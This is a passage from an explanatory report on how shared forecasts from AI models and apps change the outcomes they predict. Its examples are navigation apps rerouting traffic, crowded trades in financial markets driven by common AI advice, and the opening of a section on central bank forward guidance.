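Experiments can measure uptake directly by asking people for a forecast before and after they see advice. *Strategic Advice in the Age of Personal AI* (2026) did this with 69 participants, who played a city manager forecasting quantities such as the number of applications for a municipal grant. The researchers set the recommendations in advance and labelled them as coming from the city's AI system, a personal AI assistant or a human expert.

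On average, participants moved their forecasts 38% of the way towards the advice from the city's AI, 41% towards the personal AI's and 44% towards the human expert's. Under a second method, which gives more weight to rounds where the advice was far from the first forecast, the figures were 65%, 55% and 55%, with wide margins of error. Neither method shows a clear preference for AI or for people. *Learning from an Unknown DGP* (2026) similarly reports, using data from an earlier experiment, that people revised their beliefs by about as much whether the advice was labelled "human" or "AI".

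Averages like these can conceal very different reactions. In *How AI Responses Shape User Beliefs* (2025), participants switched from the opposite side to the AI's side in 21.0% of cases and did not change their belief at all in 22.1%.

People also have to look at the forecast before they can follow it. In later rounds of the city manager game, participants had to type a code within a few seconds to see the personal AI's advice. They obtained it in 51% of rounds when the code had four characters and 25% when it had ten. Across these ten rounds, 20 of the 69 participants never saw the advice and only three saw it every time. Failed attempts to type the longer codes explain some of the gap, but even with four characters, participants tried in only 54% of rounds.

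The shift in a crowd's average forecast is roughly the share of people who see the model's forecast multiplied by how far they move towards it. If half of the crowd sees the forecast and moves 40% of the way, the average moves 20% of the way. By the same calculation, Spiro's result rules out little, because nearly one in five Metaculus forecasters could have consulted a model and moved 40% of the way towards it without taking the average past the top of the confidence interval.

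Partly following a model is also enough to make a crowd's forecasts less diverse. If everyone moves 40% of the way towards the model's forecast, the differences between their forecasts shrink by 40%, and their average takes on 40% of the model's error. For example, if the model overestimates the number of grant applications by 100, a crowd whose own errors would have cancelled out ends up 40 too high.

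In *AI-Augmented Predictions*, Schoenegger, Park and colleagues (2024) tested whether AI assistance harms a crowd in this way. They asked 991 people six questions in November 2023, such as how many migrants would reach Europe by sea in December. Some participants could chat with a GPT-4-Turbo model told to reason like a superforecaster. Others had a "noisy" version told to be overconfident and neglect base rates (how often similar events happened in the past). A control group had a weaker model that gave no forecasts.

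Participants' errors were 24% smaller with the good assistant than in the control group, and 28% smaller with the noisy one. The noisy assistant did better than the good one only because of one question, about the computing power of the Bitcoin network, which many participants may have confused with Bitcoin's price. Without that question, the reductions were 41% with the good assistant and 29% with the noisy one. Even bad advice helped, so some of the benefit probably came from talking the question through with the AI rather than copying its number. The experiment did not measure how far each person moved towards the assistant's forecast.

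Schoenegger and colleagues found no consistent harm to the group's accuracy, measured by the median forecast in each condition. But when the Bitcoin question was excluded, the group error was 0.11 with the good assistant, 0.15 in the control group and 0.28 with the noisy assistant (lower is better). The group with the noisy assistant was less accurate than the control group, even though its members were more accurate on average as individuals. A shared error would produce this pattern, since an assistant can prevent wild guesses while biasing everyone's forecasts in the same direction. However, this was an exploratory analysis of five questions, and the researchers did not report how widely the forecasts were spread.

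A revised forecast affects an outcome only if it changes what people do. In the donation experiment, participants rated the AI as more rational, trustworthy and convincing than the human advisers. Yet they gave about the same amount whether they had talked to an AI, a person or nobody. This may be because an adviser who accommodates people's views gives them little reason to change their plans. A driver who reads that the usual road will be jammed has a much more direct reason to act.

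## What happens when a navigation app routes many drivers at once?

A navigation app forecasts how long each route will take and recommends one, usually the quickest. Drivers can act on the forecast within minutes, and each driver who takes a road slows down the others on it. A forecast that a road will be quick therefore tends to undermine itself. This effect is easier to calculate than in most other areas of forecasting, because travel times rise fairly predictably with the number of cars.

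### An example with two roads

Suppose 1,000 people drive from a suburb to a city each morning and can choose between two roads. Road A takes 20 minutes plus one minute for every 50 drivers who use it, and road B takes 30 minutes plus one minute for every 50 drivers. If 750 drivers take A and 250 take B, both roads take 35 minutes, so nobody can save time by changing roads.

*The impact of information-aware routing on road traffic* (Cabannes, 2022) defines what traffic engineers call a user equilibrium as a state in which no driver is on a route that takes longer than the quickest one available for the same trip. A system optimum is the distribution of drivers that minimises their total travel time. The two usually differ because drivers consider their own time but not the delay they cause other people.

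One morning, an incident adds 5 minutes to A. With the usual traffic, A now takes 40 minutes and B still takes 35. The app reports these times and recommends B. The result depends on how many of the 750 drivers who normally use A follow the advice:

| Drivers who switch to B | Share of A's usual drivers | Minutes on A | Minutes on B | Average for all 1,000 drivers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0% | 40 | 35 | 38.75 |
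| 125 | 17% | 37.5 | 37.5 | 37.5 |
| 188 | 25% | 36.2 | 38.8 | 37.3 |
| 375 | 50% | 32.5 | 42.5 | 38.75 |
| 750 | 100% | 25 (empty) | 50 | 50 |

If 125 drivers switch, both roads take 37.5 minutes, which is the new user equilibrium. If all 750 switch, B takes 50 minutes instead of 35, so the forecast is false even though it correctly described the traffic when it was made.

The same advice becomes harmful when too many drivers follow it. The first driver to switch saves the whole group about 15 minutes in total. Each further switch saves less, and after about 188 switches the average trip time starts to rise. Once more than half of A's drivers have switched, the average trip takes longer than it would have without the app.

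The system optimum is at about 188 switches, beyond the user equilibrium, because an extra car delays more people on A than on B. At the user equilibrium, each driver on A adds a total of about 12.5 minutes to other people's trips, and each driver on B adds about 7.5 minutes. Moving a few more drivers to B therefore reduces total travel time, although B is then the slower road. The optimum saves the average driver only about nine seconds compared with the user equilibrium, and 438 people have to take B when it is 2.5 minutes slower than A.

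If the incident continues and all 1,000 drivers choose whichever road the app last reported as quicker, they will all take B, a 50-minute trip, then all take A, a 45-minute trip, and then all return to B. Bianchin and Pasqualetti (2020), in *Routing Apps May Deteriorate Performance in Traffic Networks*, found such oscillations in a mathematical model of real-time routing, where drivers continually switched between highways to save time.

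### How information can make everyone slower

Researchers worried about these effects before smartphones existed. In *Dynamic network models and driver information systems* (1991), Ben-Akiva, de Palma and Kaysi argued that giving drivers better information could do harm as well as good. They extended a model of drivers' daily choices to include how drivers acquire and use information, but left the size of the effects to later research.

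De Palma, Arnott and Lindsey (1991) modelled a morning rush hour in which commuters choose when to leave and which of two routes to take, while the capacity of each route varies at random. Telling every driver the exact capacities lowered expected travel costs. Imperfect information did not necessarily lower them, because drivers could respond by changing their departure times in ways that made congestion worse.

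Perfect information can make every trip slower. Cabannes gives an example with 100 cars and two routes, each with a narrow road and a wide one. Scaled to minutes, a narrow road takes 20 + x/5 minutes with x cars on it, and a wide road always takes 40. The narrow road comes first on one route and last on the other. A 5-minute link joins the two narrow roads, so drivers who know about it can avoid both wide ones. When everyone uses an app that shows all the routes, half the drivers take the link and every trip takes 75 minutes.

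Whether the app helps depends on what drivers knew before. If they knew only the route over the link, they all took it and needed 85 minutes, so the app saves everyone 10 minutes. If they didn't know about the link, they split evenly between the ordinary routes and needed 70 minutes, so the app adds 5 minutes to every trip. This slowdown is a version of Braess's paradox, in which a new road makes every trip slower. Bittihn and Schadschneider (2020), in *Braess' paradox in the age of traffic information*, found that the paradox can still occur when simulated drivers use information like that from modern apps.

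Acemoglu, Makhdoumi and colleagues (2016), in *Informational Braess' Paradox*, studied what happens when only some drivers learn about more roads. In their example, one group of drivers can take a direct road or a two-stage route. These drivers then learn about another road for the first stage, one that a second group already uses. Many of them move to it, the second group leaves it for the direct road, and the direct road becomes slower. Travel times rise by 10% for both groups, even the one that received the information.

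Acemoglu and colleagues proved that this cannot happen in a network made of sections joined end to end, if every route through a section includes a road that no other route uses. In any other network with one origin and one destination, some pattern of delays will produce the paradox. Few real networks have the safe structure, so the paradox is difficult to rule out. But the theorem does not show that delays on real streets follow such a pattern. The result also depends on how harm is defined. *How does information affect asymmetric congestion games?* (2019) found that every network is immune under another definition of performance.

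### Simulations of rising app use

*Negative externalities of GPS-enabled routing applications* (Thai, Laurent-Brouty and Bayen, 2016) models traffic in Los Angeles as the share of drivers with a navigation app grows. The other drivers in the model know little about small roads. According to a passage of the results quoted in Boing Boing's *GPS routing increases city throughput by shifting traffic jams onto residential streets* (2018), the total distance driven fell because routes became more efficient. But every 10% increase in app users brought a large relative increase in traffic on low-capacity roads, which had carried little before.

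Cabannes reports later simulations by the same research group at Berkeley. In one, 20,000 drivers an hour wanted to use a highway with a capacity of 6,000 cars, and only app users knew about two parallel roads with a capacity of 2,000 each. As app use rose, drivers filled one parallel road and then the other. At 18% app use, all three routes took equally long, and further increases changed nothing. In a model of Los Angeles, almost all app users on one trip across the city took the same shortcut until app users made up 35% of drivers. At that point, the shortcut was no longer quicker than the alternatives.

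These two models assume that app users always settle into an equilibrium, so they cannot show the overreaction in the two-road example. Cabannes also describes a simulation of individual vehicles on the I-210 freeway near Pasadena, where app users followed current travel times, updated every minute. As the researchers increased app use on a single trip, the average time drivers could have saved by taking the quickest route generally fell. But this potential saving rose slightly at several points from 30% app use upwards, because many drivers moved to routes that looked quick and then became slow. Cabannes concludes that above 30%, an app's predictions become less efficient if they don't account for their own effect on traffic.

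Cornacchia, Pedreschi and colleagues (2024), in *The traffic concentration effects of urban navigation services*, used real recommendations from Google Maps, Bing Maps, Mapbox and TomTom in simulations of Florence, Milan and Rome. They raised the share of drivers who followed one service from 0% to 100%. The other drivers took the fastest route with some random variation, to represent imperfect knowledge. When everyone followed a service, drivers used 12–14% fewer road segments in Florence, 4–7% fewer in Milan and 10–14% fewer in Rome. Combining services gave similar results, which is unsurprising because their routes overlapped by 76% on average.

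The effect on carbon dioxide emissions, which rise with congestion, varied by city. In heavy traffic in Milan, emissions fell by 19–22% when all drivers used Google Maps or TomTom. In Rome, emissions were lowest when 40% of drivers used Google Maps, and at high levels of use they were up to 2.2% higher than with no app. For Bing Maps, emissions were lowest at 20% use, and the increase reached 9.1%. Cornacchia and colleagues suggest that the services sent drivers to major roads that had room in Milan but were already busy in Rome.

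The Italian results may overstate the harm from heavy use. The researchers requested routes for future dates, so the recommendations were based on typical traffic and could not account for jams that formed during the simulation. A live app would respond to those jams, though perhaps too strongly.

The Italian and Los Angeles simulations also differ in where the traffic goes. Apps moved drivers onto small streets in Los Angeles and onto major roads in Italy, probably because the researchers made different assumptions about drivers without an app. In the Los Angeles model these drivers mostly stayed on large roads, while in the Italian one they were already spread over many streets.

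There is no general threshold at which apps become harmful. *Impact of navigation apps on congestion and spread dynamics* (2024) reports that its simulated traffic system performed better when 30–60% of drivers followed live routing, but the Italian results show that the best share can differ greatly even between services in the same city. Some simulations find a clear overall benefit. In one by Google for Salt Lake City, cited by Cornacchia and colleagues, the company's routing cut average travel time by 6.5% and emissions by 1.7%.

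### Evidence from real roads

The I-210 also provides some of the best field evidence that traffic has moved. Cabannes compared the freeway with four parallel routes that Google Maps often suggested. On one afternoon in March 2014, freeway traffic slowed until the trip took about as long as on the alternatives, and the times stayed nearly equal from 4 to 5 pm, as they would in a user equilibrium. Between 2013 and 2017, the typical number of cars leaving the freeway in the evening peak rose by half at one exit and tripled at another.

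Over one year, trips on the parallel routes became about 20% slower, or roughly five minutes longer, while the freeway trip stayed at about 15 minutes. If apps were diverting drivers, this did not visibly shorten the freeway trip. Cabannes suggests that new drivers may have replaced those who left, or that too few left to make a difference. The freeway trip might also have become slower if no drivers had been diverted.

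Road sensors count cars but don't record where they are going or whether the driver is using an app. Cabannes thinks growth in demand is unlikely to explain the whole increase at the exits, but the data cannot show how much of it the apps caused. Local studies of through traffic have the same problem, because some drivers would have known the shortcuts without an app. In Fremont, California, a 2019 study found that 10% of the rush-hour traffic expected on a freeway was using two city roads instead. In nearby Pleasanton, 84% of the traffic on one street in 2016 was passing through.

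Residents' complaints show what kinds of harm occur, but not how common they are. *Traffic jam by GPS* (Schade, Savino and colleagues, 2024) analysed 90 news articles about traffic incidents caused by navigation technology and identified problems with congestion and safety. News articles may overrepresent harm, because journalists have less reason to write about a street that became quieter.

*The power of collaboration* (Arora and Kreidieh, 2026) describes the strongest field experiment, a six-month test by Google in ten large US cities. Google chose about 100 congested road segments in each city and changed its routing to favour alternatives with similar travel times and road types. It applied the change to a whole city on some days and not on others, because rerouting one driver also affects other drivers' trips.

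The change altered the recommendations for fewer than 2% of trips. Speeds rose by about 2% on the targeted segments and by 0.35% across all affected segments, including those that received the diverted cars. This wider gain was 0.5% during the morning and afternoon peaks. The change therefore did more than move the jam elsewhere, although these are averages and some individual roads may have become slower. A measurable effect from such a small change is consistent with the two-road example, where the first few drivers to switch bring the largest benefit.

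The experiment shows that Google's usual recommendations left some avoidable congestion. It compared two ways of routing drivers, so it does not show whether ordinary navigation makes traffic better or worse than having no app.

Drivers may also learn not to overreact. *Congestion Information and Efficiency* reports a laboratory experiment in which telling everyone about congestion made travel less efficient at first but more efficient in the long run, as people adjusted their behaviour. This is more reassuring for a daily commute than for a sudden road closure, which gives drivers little chance to learn.

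### Forecasts that anticipate their own effect

Anticipatory route guidance predicts the traffic that will exist after drivers have responded to the guidance. Kaysi (1992), in *Framework and Models for the Provision of Real-Time Driver Information*, set out its main requirements, which are to base advice on future traffic, include drivers' expected response in the prediction, and keep the advice consistent with the predicted traffic. Kaysi called guidance valid if the recommended route is quicker than the alternatives for a driver leaving at that time. In the two-road example, "take B" is valid only if fewer than 125 drivers switch.

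An app can repeat a calculation to look for recommendations that are consistent with the traffic they produce. It starts with a set of recommendations, estimates how many drivers will follow them, calculates the resulting travel times, and revises the recommendations until the predicted times give no reason to change them.

The difficulty is knowing how drivers will respond. Suppose the app predicts that 40% of drivers will follow its advice, so it recommends B to 312 of the drivers on A to move 125. If 80% follow it, about 250 drivers switch, and A takes 35 minutes while B takes 40, which reverses the original five-minute gap. Kaysi concluded in 1992 that models of traffic and driver behaviour were not yet good enough for the task. Apps now have far more data, but drivers can still ignore their recommendations.

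Another way to stop oscillations, proposed by Bianchin and Pasqualetti, is to limit how quickly drivers react. If the app first moves 62 drivers to B, the gap between the roads falls from 5 minutes to about 2.5. It can then measure the traffic again and move another 31. The app doesn't need to know as much about how drivers behave, but some people stay on the slower road longer than necessary.

To make its forecast of travel times come true, the app has to give different drivers different advice. In the two-road example, the self-consistent forecast is 37.5 minutes for both roads. If the app only announced that forecast, nobody on A would have a reason to switch, and the times would stay at 40 and 35 minutes.

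### Splitting drivers between routes

An app can split drivers to reach the user equilibrium or go further towards the system optimum. Up to the user equilibrium, nobody who follows the advice is worse off than they would be on the other road. Beyond it, some drivers have to take a slower route for other people's benefit. Those who find out may ignore the advice or switch to another app.

Drivers may not need to sacrifice much. In *Understanding congested travel in urban areas*, Çolak, Lima and González simulated central routing that gave varying weight to the common good, and found that a moderate weight was enough to save significant travel time overall. The Register (2016) reported that the study covered five urban areas, including Boston and Rio de Janeiro, and that participating drivers would take "a slightly less convenient route". Google's experiment limited the sacrifice by choosing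 alternatives that took about as long as the usual route.

Finding the best split of drivers across routes requires an estimate of the delay that each driver causes everyone else. *Real-time marginal cost estimation for eco-routing navigation guidance*, from the University of Minnesota Center for Transportation Studies, describes this delay as difficult to calculate, especially in real time, and proposes an approximation. Language models may offer another way to coordinate routes. *An LLM-Powered Cooperative Framework for Large-Scale Multi-Vehicle Navigation* (2025) used them to route vehicles in a simulation of New York City, and congestion in the busiest areas was much lower than with a standard shortest-path method.

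Reducing total delay does not necessarily protect the people who live beside the new routes. Cabannes notes that routing apps consider how many cars a street can carry in an hour, but not how much daily traffic planners intended it to have. The apps can therefore treat a quiet street as unused capacity. An operator could limit the traffic it sends down such streets, but drivers would then save less time.

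Cities can also make shortcuts less attractive, as Fremont did with stop signs, speed bumps and new signal timings. In Cabannes's simplified model of Fremont, the city's best policy of this kind raises the share of commuters on the freeway from 80% to 85%, but increases their travel time from 24 to 25 units. Speed bumps also slow everyone else on the street, including residents. Changing speed limits may have fewer drawbacks. *A computational framework for quantifying route diversification in road networks* (2025) found that adjusting the limits on roads that attract many routes can spread drivers out without making travel less efficient.

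## Can shared AI models cause crowded trades in financial markets?

A crowded trade is a position that many investors hold and could not all sell at once without sharply lowering the price. When drivers follow the same forecast, they slow each other down immediately. Investors may instead help each other at first, because their purchases raise the price, but they harm each other later when they sell.

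Suppose a popular model forecasts that a stock will rise. Ten funds each buy $100 million of it, using $20 million of their own money and $80 million borrowed from lenders who let them hold shares worth up to five times their own money. Their buying pushes the price up, which makes the forecast look right. Then an outside investor who needs cash sells, and the price falls by 2%. Each fund loses $2 million, which leaves it with $98 million of shares and $18 million of its own money. It may now hold only $90 million of shares, so it must sell $8 million.

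If every $80 million of sales lowers the price by 1%, the ten funds' sales lower it by another 1%. That forces more sales, and the price falls by about 3.8% in total. The fall would be about 2.1% with only one such fund and about 10% with twenty. Each fund starts with the same position and the same rules in all three cases, so it could not see the danger from its own accounts. The original forecast may even have been right about the company's value.

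### The losses of August 2007

The closest precedent involves statistical models much simpler than today's AI. In the week of 6 August 2007, some of the most consistently profitable quantitative hedge funds, which choose investments by computer model, suddenly lost money. *What Happened To The Quants In August 2007?* (Khandani and Lo, 2007) cites press reports of losses of 5% to 30% for the month to date. Most of the funds were "market-neutral", meaning that they bought some shares and bet against others in equal amounts, so a general rise or fall in the market should have had little effect on them.

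Hedge funds rarely disclose their trades, so Khandani and Lo simulated a simple strategy of the same type. Each day it bought the previous day's losers and bet against the previous day's winners. In the last column of the table, the simulated fund has $8 of positions for every $1 of its investors' money.

| Date in August 2007 | S&P 500 share index | Test strategy | Test strategy with borrowing |
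|---|---|---|---|
| Tuesday 7 | +0.62% | −1.16% | −4.64% |
| Wednesday 8 | +1.44% | −2.83% | −11.33% |
| Thursday 9 | −2.95% | −2.86% | −11.43% |
| Friday 10 | +0.04% | +5.92% | +23.67% |

The strategy lost heavily on two days when the market rose, then recovered most of the loss on Friday, when the market barely moved. Khandani and Lo infer that at least one large fund quickly sold a market-neutral portfolio, perhaps to cover losses on mortgage investments. Its sales moved prices against every fund with similar positions. Those funds then reduced their positions to limit risk, which caused further losses. The rebound suggests that the shares had not become less valuable. A fund that kept all its positions would have lost less than 2% over the week, while one that sold on Thursday would have missed the recovery.

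The funds held similar positions partly because they had found the same patterns in the same historical data. Many also used standard risk software from a few suppliers. Competition had reduced the test strategy's average daily return from 0.57% in 1998 to 0.13% in 2007, so a fund would have needed to borrow enough to invest more than four times as much to earn as much as before. The extra borrowing made the funds more vulnerable to a small fall in prices.

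Khandani and Lo call their explanation tentative because they had no records from the funds. In a follow-up with the same main title, *What happened to the quants in August 2007?*, Khandani and Lo (2010) used transactions data to identify two rapid sell-offs, one lasting 45 minutes on 1 August and another on the morning of 6 August. They also found signs that traders who normally stand ready to buy and sell began to withdraw their money on 8 August, which would have left fewer buyers when the funds needed them.

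### Experiments with AI traders

Ross and colleagues tested whether language models trade alike. They gave seven models 64 scenarios that varied the gap between a share's price and its true value, the recent price trend, volatility and analysts' opinions. For each model, they subtracted the part of its trading that the price gap explained, then measured how strongly the remainders correlated between models.

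The correlation was higher between more capable models, which matches evidence from multiple-choice tests that better models tend to make the same mistakes. Ross and colleagues measured capability with general tests unrelated to trading. Capability and whether two models came from the same company together explained about half of the variation in correlation between pairs, but sharing a company made no detectable difference. Averaging over any number of models could not reduce the variance of the remainder below about half that of a single model.

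The statistics overstate the certainty of this result. Seven models form 21 pairs, but each model appears in six of them, so the pairs are not 21 independent observations. The remainders also may not be errors. If analysts are pessimistic for good reasons, capable models may all sell because selling is the right response to the scenario.

Ross and colleagues then simulated a market in one share over 100 rounds. The share's true value started at 100, jumped to 120 and later fell to 90. Prices became more accurate as AI traders, all using the same model within a run, replaced more of the "noise traders", who bought and sold at random. With only AI traders, prices differed from the true value by an average of about 1.3 to 2.1, depending on which of three models the traders used. Gemini 2.0 Flash Lite, which placed the largest orders for any given mispricing, produced the most accurate prices.

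The effect reversed when the AI traders received false information. In every round, they read eight comments claiming that the displayed estimate of the share's value was 25–30% too high. In markets with only AI traders, the price was then five to seven times as far from the true value as in markets with only noise traders. Every order the AI traders placed moved the price towards the true value when the comments were neutral, but only 42% to 68% did when the comments were false, depending on the model.

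This was a severe test, since the comments all agreed and told the traders to use the lower value. The experiment therefore partly measured how well the models follow instructions. No one in the market had independent research that would let them profit by correcting the price, as professional investors might. Each condition had only three runs, or five in the experiment without false comments, and the researchers wrote all the prompts. The simulation shows that shared false information can make accurate traders harmful, but it doesn't measure how often this would happen in a real market.

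### When the number of AI providers matters

Spreading users over several providers seems an obvious remedy for any crowding caused by a shared model. *Decorrelating the Advice Layer* (Kohli, 2026) tested this in a simulation of AI-managed savings. Each client had an AI agent that formed opinions about 20 large American companies, chose a portfolio and traded. The price movements came from 33 years of real data, and the agents' trades moved prices further.

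Many agents also followed automatic safety rules. Half reduced their clients' holdings when prices became more volatile, and 30% cut them by 50% when a client had lost more than 15%. Agents were more likely to revise portfolios after large market movements, because that is when clients tend to open their apps.

Based on chatbot usage in September 2026, Kohli estimated that 80.5% of clients would use one provider. At that concentration, the agents' opinions were equivalent to those of about two independent investors, however many clients there were. Even if no provider had a significant share, they would be equivalent to those of only 3.5 investors, because models from different companies also agree with each other.

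The simulated market became more fragile as AI agents managed more of its money. In the worst 1% of five-day periods, the agents' trading lowered the share index by at least 0.62% when they managed 1% of the market and by at least 2.16% when they managed 15%. These effects were 1.5 to 1.9 times as large as those of a traditional automated adviser that had the same opinions but reviewed each client only once a month.

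The large market-wide falls came mainly from the safety rules, which made many agents reduce their holdings in all the companies at the same time, whichever model they used. Concentration on one provider did not increase these falls, because an agent that prefers one company to another sells shares in the second to buy shares in the first, which withdraws little money from the market.

The remedies that worked therefore changed how and when the agents traded:

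| Change to the AI agents | Effect on market-wide falls in the worst periods |
|---|---|
| Spread clients equally over ten providers | No clear change |
| Add a large random component to each agent's opinions | 12% larger |
| Carry out each trade over five days | 24% smaller |
| Vary the safety rules from client to client | 52% smaller |
| Limit the agents' total daily trading when it becomes heavy | 27–59% smaller, depending on the limit |
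| Combine slower trades, varied rules and a trading limit | 63% smaller |

The combination had no measurable cost to clients. Random opinions were expensive because they made agents trade constantly, and the largest amount of randomness cost clients the equivalent of about 2.3% a year. Varying the thresholds was the best remedy for agents that sold when volatility rose, while trading more slowly was best for those that sold after a loss.

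Concentration did matter when only one provider made a mistake. Kohli gave the agents a false pessimistic signal for five days. The signal lowered the market by about 1.05% when it affected only a provider with 80% of clients, and by 0.19% when it affected only one of ten equal providers. When every provider received the same signal, the number of providers made almost no difference.

Kohli also concludes that shared opinions cause crowding in individual shares and that a variety of models would help. The simulation gives only weak support for that remedy. With ten equal providers, price distortions between shares were 1% to 5% smaller, and the smaller of these reductions could easily be due to chance. Tailoring the advice more closely to each client reduced the distortions by 10% to 15%.

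When Kohli replayed past crises with AI agents managing 10% of the market, the agents made the 2020 crash about 8.6 percentage points deeper. They did not deepen the 2008 crash, because they sold early in the long decline and had started buying again before the market reached its lowest point. These estimates depend heavily on the rules Kohli chose. The agents were simple programs rather than language models, and the simulation represented other investors only through a formula for price impact. Real investors might buy when the AI agents sold, or sell ahead of them.

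Nagaraj and Lee (2026), in *Agentic AI Systems and Financial Stability*, emphasize the number of models more. They argue mathematically that a fault in a shared model creates a risk that adding more agents cannot reduce, so regulators need to limit dependence on any one model in advance. Their numbers are only illustrative. The argument is compatible with Kohli's result that concentration mattered when one dominant provider had a fault. Both papers leave open whether faults in a model or automatic selling rules would cause more damage in practice.

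### Trading during ChatGPT outages

Kohli cites a March 2026 survey of 938 American investors in which 62% used AI tools for investment decisions and 22% used them to help with portfolio decisions. The advice can be highly concentrated. ThinkAdvisor's *chatbots chase headlines when picking stocks research finds* (2026) describes a test in which ChatGPT held about 20 investments and kept 18% to 20% of the money in Nvidia. Other chatbots showed a similar pattern. The underlying paper, *AI managed household portfolios*, found that media attention was the main influence on the recommendations. News coverage could therefore lead people to the same investments even if they use different chatbots.

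ChatGPT outages can help show how investors use this advice, because they happen without warning and usually for reasons unrelated to the stock market. Chong's *Generative AI and the stock market* describes research by Qiang Cheng, Pengkai Lin and Yue Zhao on eight outages in 2023. Trading volume fell by roughly 10% of its average level. The fall began about half an hour into an outage, which suggests that investors were using ChatGPT to analyse information rather than to place orders. It was larger for companies with news that day, and larger among professional investors than among private ones.

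In *When ChatGPT Stops Talking*, Xiaoxue He (2026) looked for signs of crowding by comparing trading in 2,340 companies' shares during 21 ChatGPT outages in 2023 and 2024 with trading at the same times on the previous five days. During the outages, private investors' trading volume fell by 5.6% and share prices moved together less. The strongest common pattern explained 11% of price movements across the market, compared with 17% at other times. Volatility fell by about 9%, and the part of it shared across the market fell by 27.5%.

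These results fit the idea that ChatGPT makes investors trade alike, but the most direct measure does not clearly support it. If ChatGPT pushed private investors to the same side of the market, the gap between their purchases and sales should have narrowed during outages. The study found no statistically significant change in that gap, although it varied more during outages. Market-wide volatility also affects all shares at once, so on that question the study effectively has closer to 21 observations than to the 1.6 million in its data.

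Lower volatility during ChatGPT outages could have two explanations. ChatGPT may help investors react to real information, in which case prices move more when it is available but end up more accurate. It may also lead investors to overreact together, in which case prices should later reverse. Chong reports that Cheng, Lin and Zhao's evidence on price efficiency favoured the first explanation. A study by He found that when ChatGPT was available, prices tended to fall after heavy selling by private investors and then recover within three to five days. The recovery was weaker after outages, but the difference was only marginally significant, and there was no equally clear pattern for purchases.

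The two studies may disagree partly because different kinds of investors were trading. A professional who uses ChatGPT to summarise a company's accounts may combine the summary with independent research, while a private investor may simply follow ChatGPT's answer. Neither study observed what people asked, what ChatGPT told them or which trades they made as a result.

Other field evidence is also mixed. *ChatGPT can level the playing field for retail investors* (Koziatek, 2025) reports that private investors' trades around companies' earnings calls have become more like professionals' trades since ChatGPT's release. This could mean that private investors are better informed, but it could also leave fewer people willing to take the other side of a trade. CUHK Business School describes research on investors' actual questions to a chatbot. One of the researchers, Professor Wu, says the answers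 mostly echo existing market sentiment, though users who act on them together could still raise a share's price.

Evidence from Italy's temporary ban on ChatGPT suggests the opposite. According to the summary in He's paper, Even-Tov and colleagues found that investors' holdings became more correlated and their portfolios more volatile during the ban. Access to ChatGPT seems to have improved those investors' diversification.

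### Do AI traders copy one another?

AI traders may be less likely than people to follow a crowd. In classic herding experiments, participants choose one after another and can see earlier choices. Each also has private information, and herding occurs when people ignore it and copy those who went before. A paper by He reports that when Hansen and Lee repeated such experiments with language models, the models relied more on their private information than people had. The researchers could still make the models herd by explicitly guiding them towards decisions that maximised profit.

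The type of AI can also affect how readily simulated investors withdraw their money from a fund. Sophia Kazinnik and a colleague compared language models with Q-learning, a method that learns by trial and error which actions earn rewards, in a simulation where each withdrawal could hurt the investors who stayed. In an interview with the Stanford Digital Economy Lab (2025), Kazinnik said that the Q-learning investors tended strongly to leave early. The language models stayed closer to the best choices according to economic theory and did not overreact, so Kazinnik considers them safer for financial stability.

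However, a trade can become crowded without anyone copying anyone else. If a million people give the same model the same news, it may advise them all to sell, even though each conversation is separate. Herding experiments give each participant different private information, which users of one model may lack. The reassuring laboratory results therefore provide little evidence about crowding that comes from a shared source.

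### When a trusted market forecaster proves itself wrong

A famous investor's forecasts can be self-fulfilling for a while. If Warren Buffett buys a company's existing shares, other investors may copy the purchase and push the price up. But the higher price does not necessarily make the company more profitable, and if its earnings disappoint, the price eventually falls again.

The result can be different when a forecast changes how much money is available for new investments. Suppose private equity firms, which invest in companies not traded on a stock exchange, have ten possible projects of equal size. The best would return 20%, the next 18%, and so on down to 2%, for an average of 11%. A trusted forecaster warns that private equity will return only 5%, and investors withdraw half their money. If the firms can tell which projects are best, they keep the top five, and the warning raises their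 average return from 11% to 16%.

Investors might then conclude that the forecaster is incompetent, although the warning could have been reasonable if nobody had acted on it. They might also learn from repeated cases to allow for each other's reactions, which should shrink the error. Such learning is easier in a market where similar forecasts appear often than after a single warning about a rare crisis. It is hard to test for with real data, because many other things affect how much money flows into private equity and how well its investments perform.

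A widely trusted AI forecaster could have either effect. A recommendation to buy existing shares would tend to raise their price at first, while a warning that reduced funding for new projects could improve the average quality of those still funded. An average return of 16% would not show that the warning had been useful, because the rejected projects in the example would all have made money too. Whether anyone benefits depends on what investors do with the money instead.

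### What regulators have said

Financial regulators describe crowding through shared AI models mainly as a possible harm. Kohli cites reports that identify herding and dependence on a few providers as ways AI could threaten stability. The reports come from the Financial Stability Board (an international body that monitors the financial system), the Bank of England (April 2025), the International Monetary Fund and the International Organization of Securities Commissions. According to a paper by He, which cites several of the same warnings, evidence from real markets remains scarce.

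The Financial Stability Board returned to the subject in June 2026 with a consultation on how financial firms should adopt AI responsibly. According to DWealth News' *Is AI Going to Crash Financial Markets?*, the board separately named AI as a potential source of new vulnerabilities but did not warn firms against using it. Its concerns included dependence on outside suppliers and concentration among them. Chong reports that the board also cited the ChatGPT outage study as an example of how researchers can detect AI's influence on price volatility.

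*Artificial Intelligence and Systemic Risk* (Meng and Chen, 2026) goes further than the regulators, presenting a model in which herding by algorithms, investors' dependence on AI and the effect of forecasts on prices strengthen one another. The events of August 2007 show that crowded computer-driven trades can cause large losses, and the outage studies show that ChatGPT affects trading. But researchers have not yet traced a market crash to a shared language model.

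If Kohli is right, counting providers would be a poor way for regulators to watch for crowded trades. Across 240 simulated economies, the concentration of providers did not help predict the severity of later market-wide falls. A measure that combined the AI agents' total trading with market volatility and price impact explained just over half of the variation in severity. Regulators could calculate this measure only if advisory platforms reported their combined purchases and sales, which they could do without revealing any client's trades.

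## What does central bank forward guidance show about one authoritative forecaster?

A central bank is probably the closest precedent for a single forecaster that a whole market follows. It controls a very short-term interest rate, such as the rate banks charge each other for overnight loans. The cost of a mortgage or a company loan depends more on what investors expect that rate to be over the next several years. Central banks therefore tell the public where the rate is likely to go, a practice called forward guidance.

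### Forecasts and promises

*Macroeconomic Effects of Federal Reserve Forward Guidance* (Campbell, Evans and colleagues, 2012) distinguishes two kinds of guidance. Delphic guidance is a forecast of the economy and of the bank's likely decisions, and it leaves the bank free to decide differently later. Odyssean guidance is a promise, and is named after Odysseus, who had himself tied to a mast so that he could not follow the Sirens.

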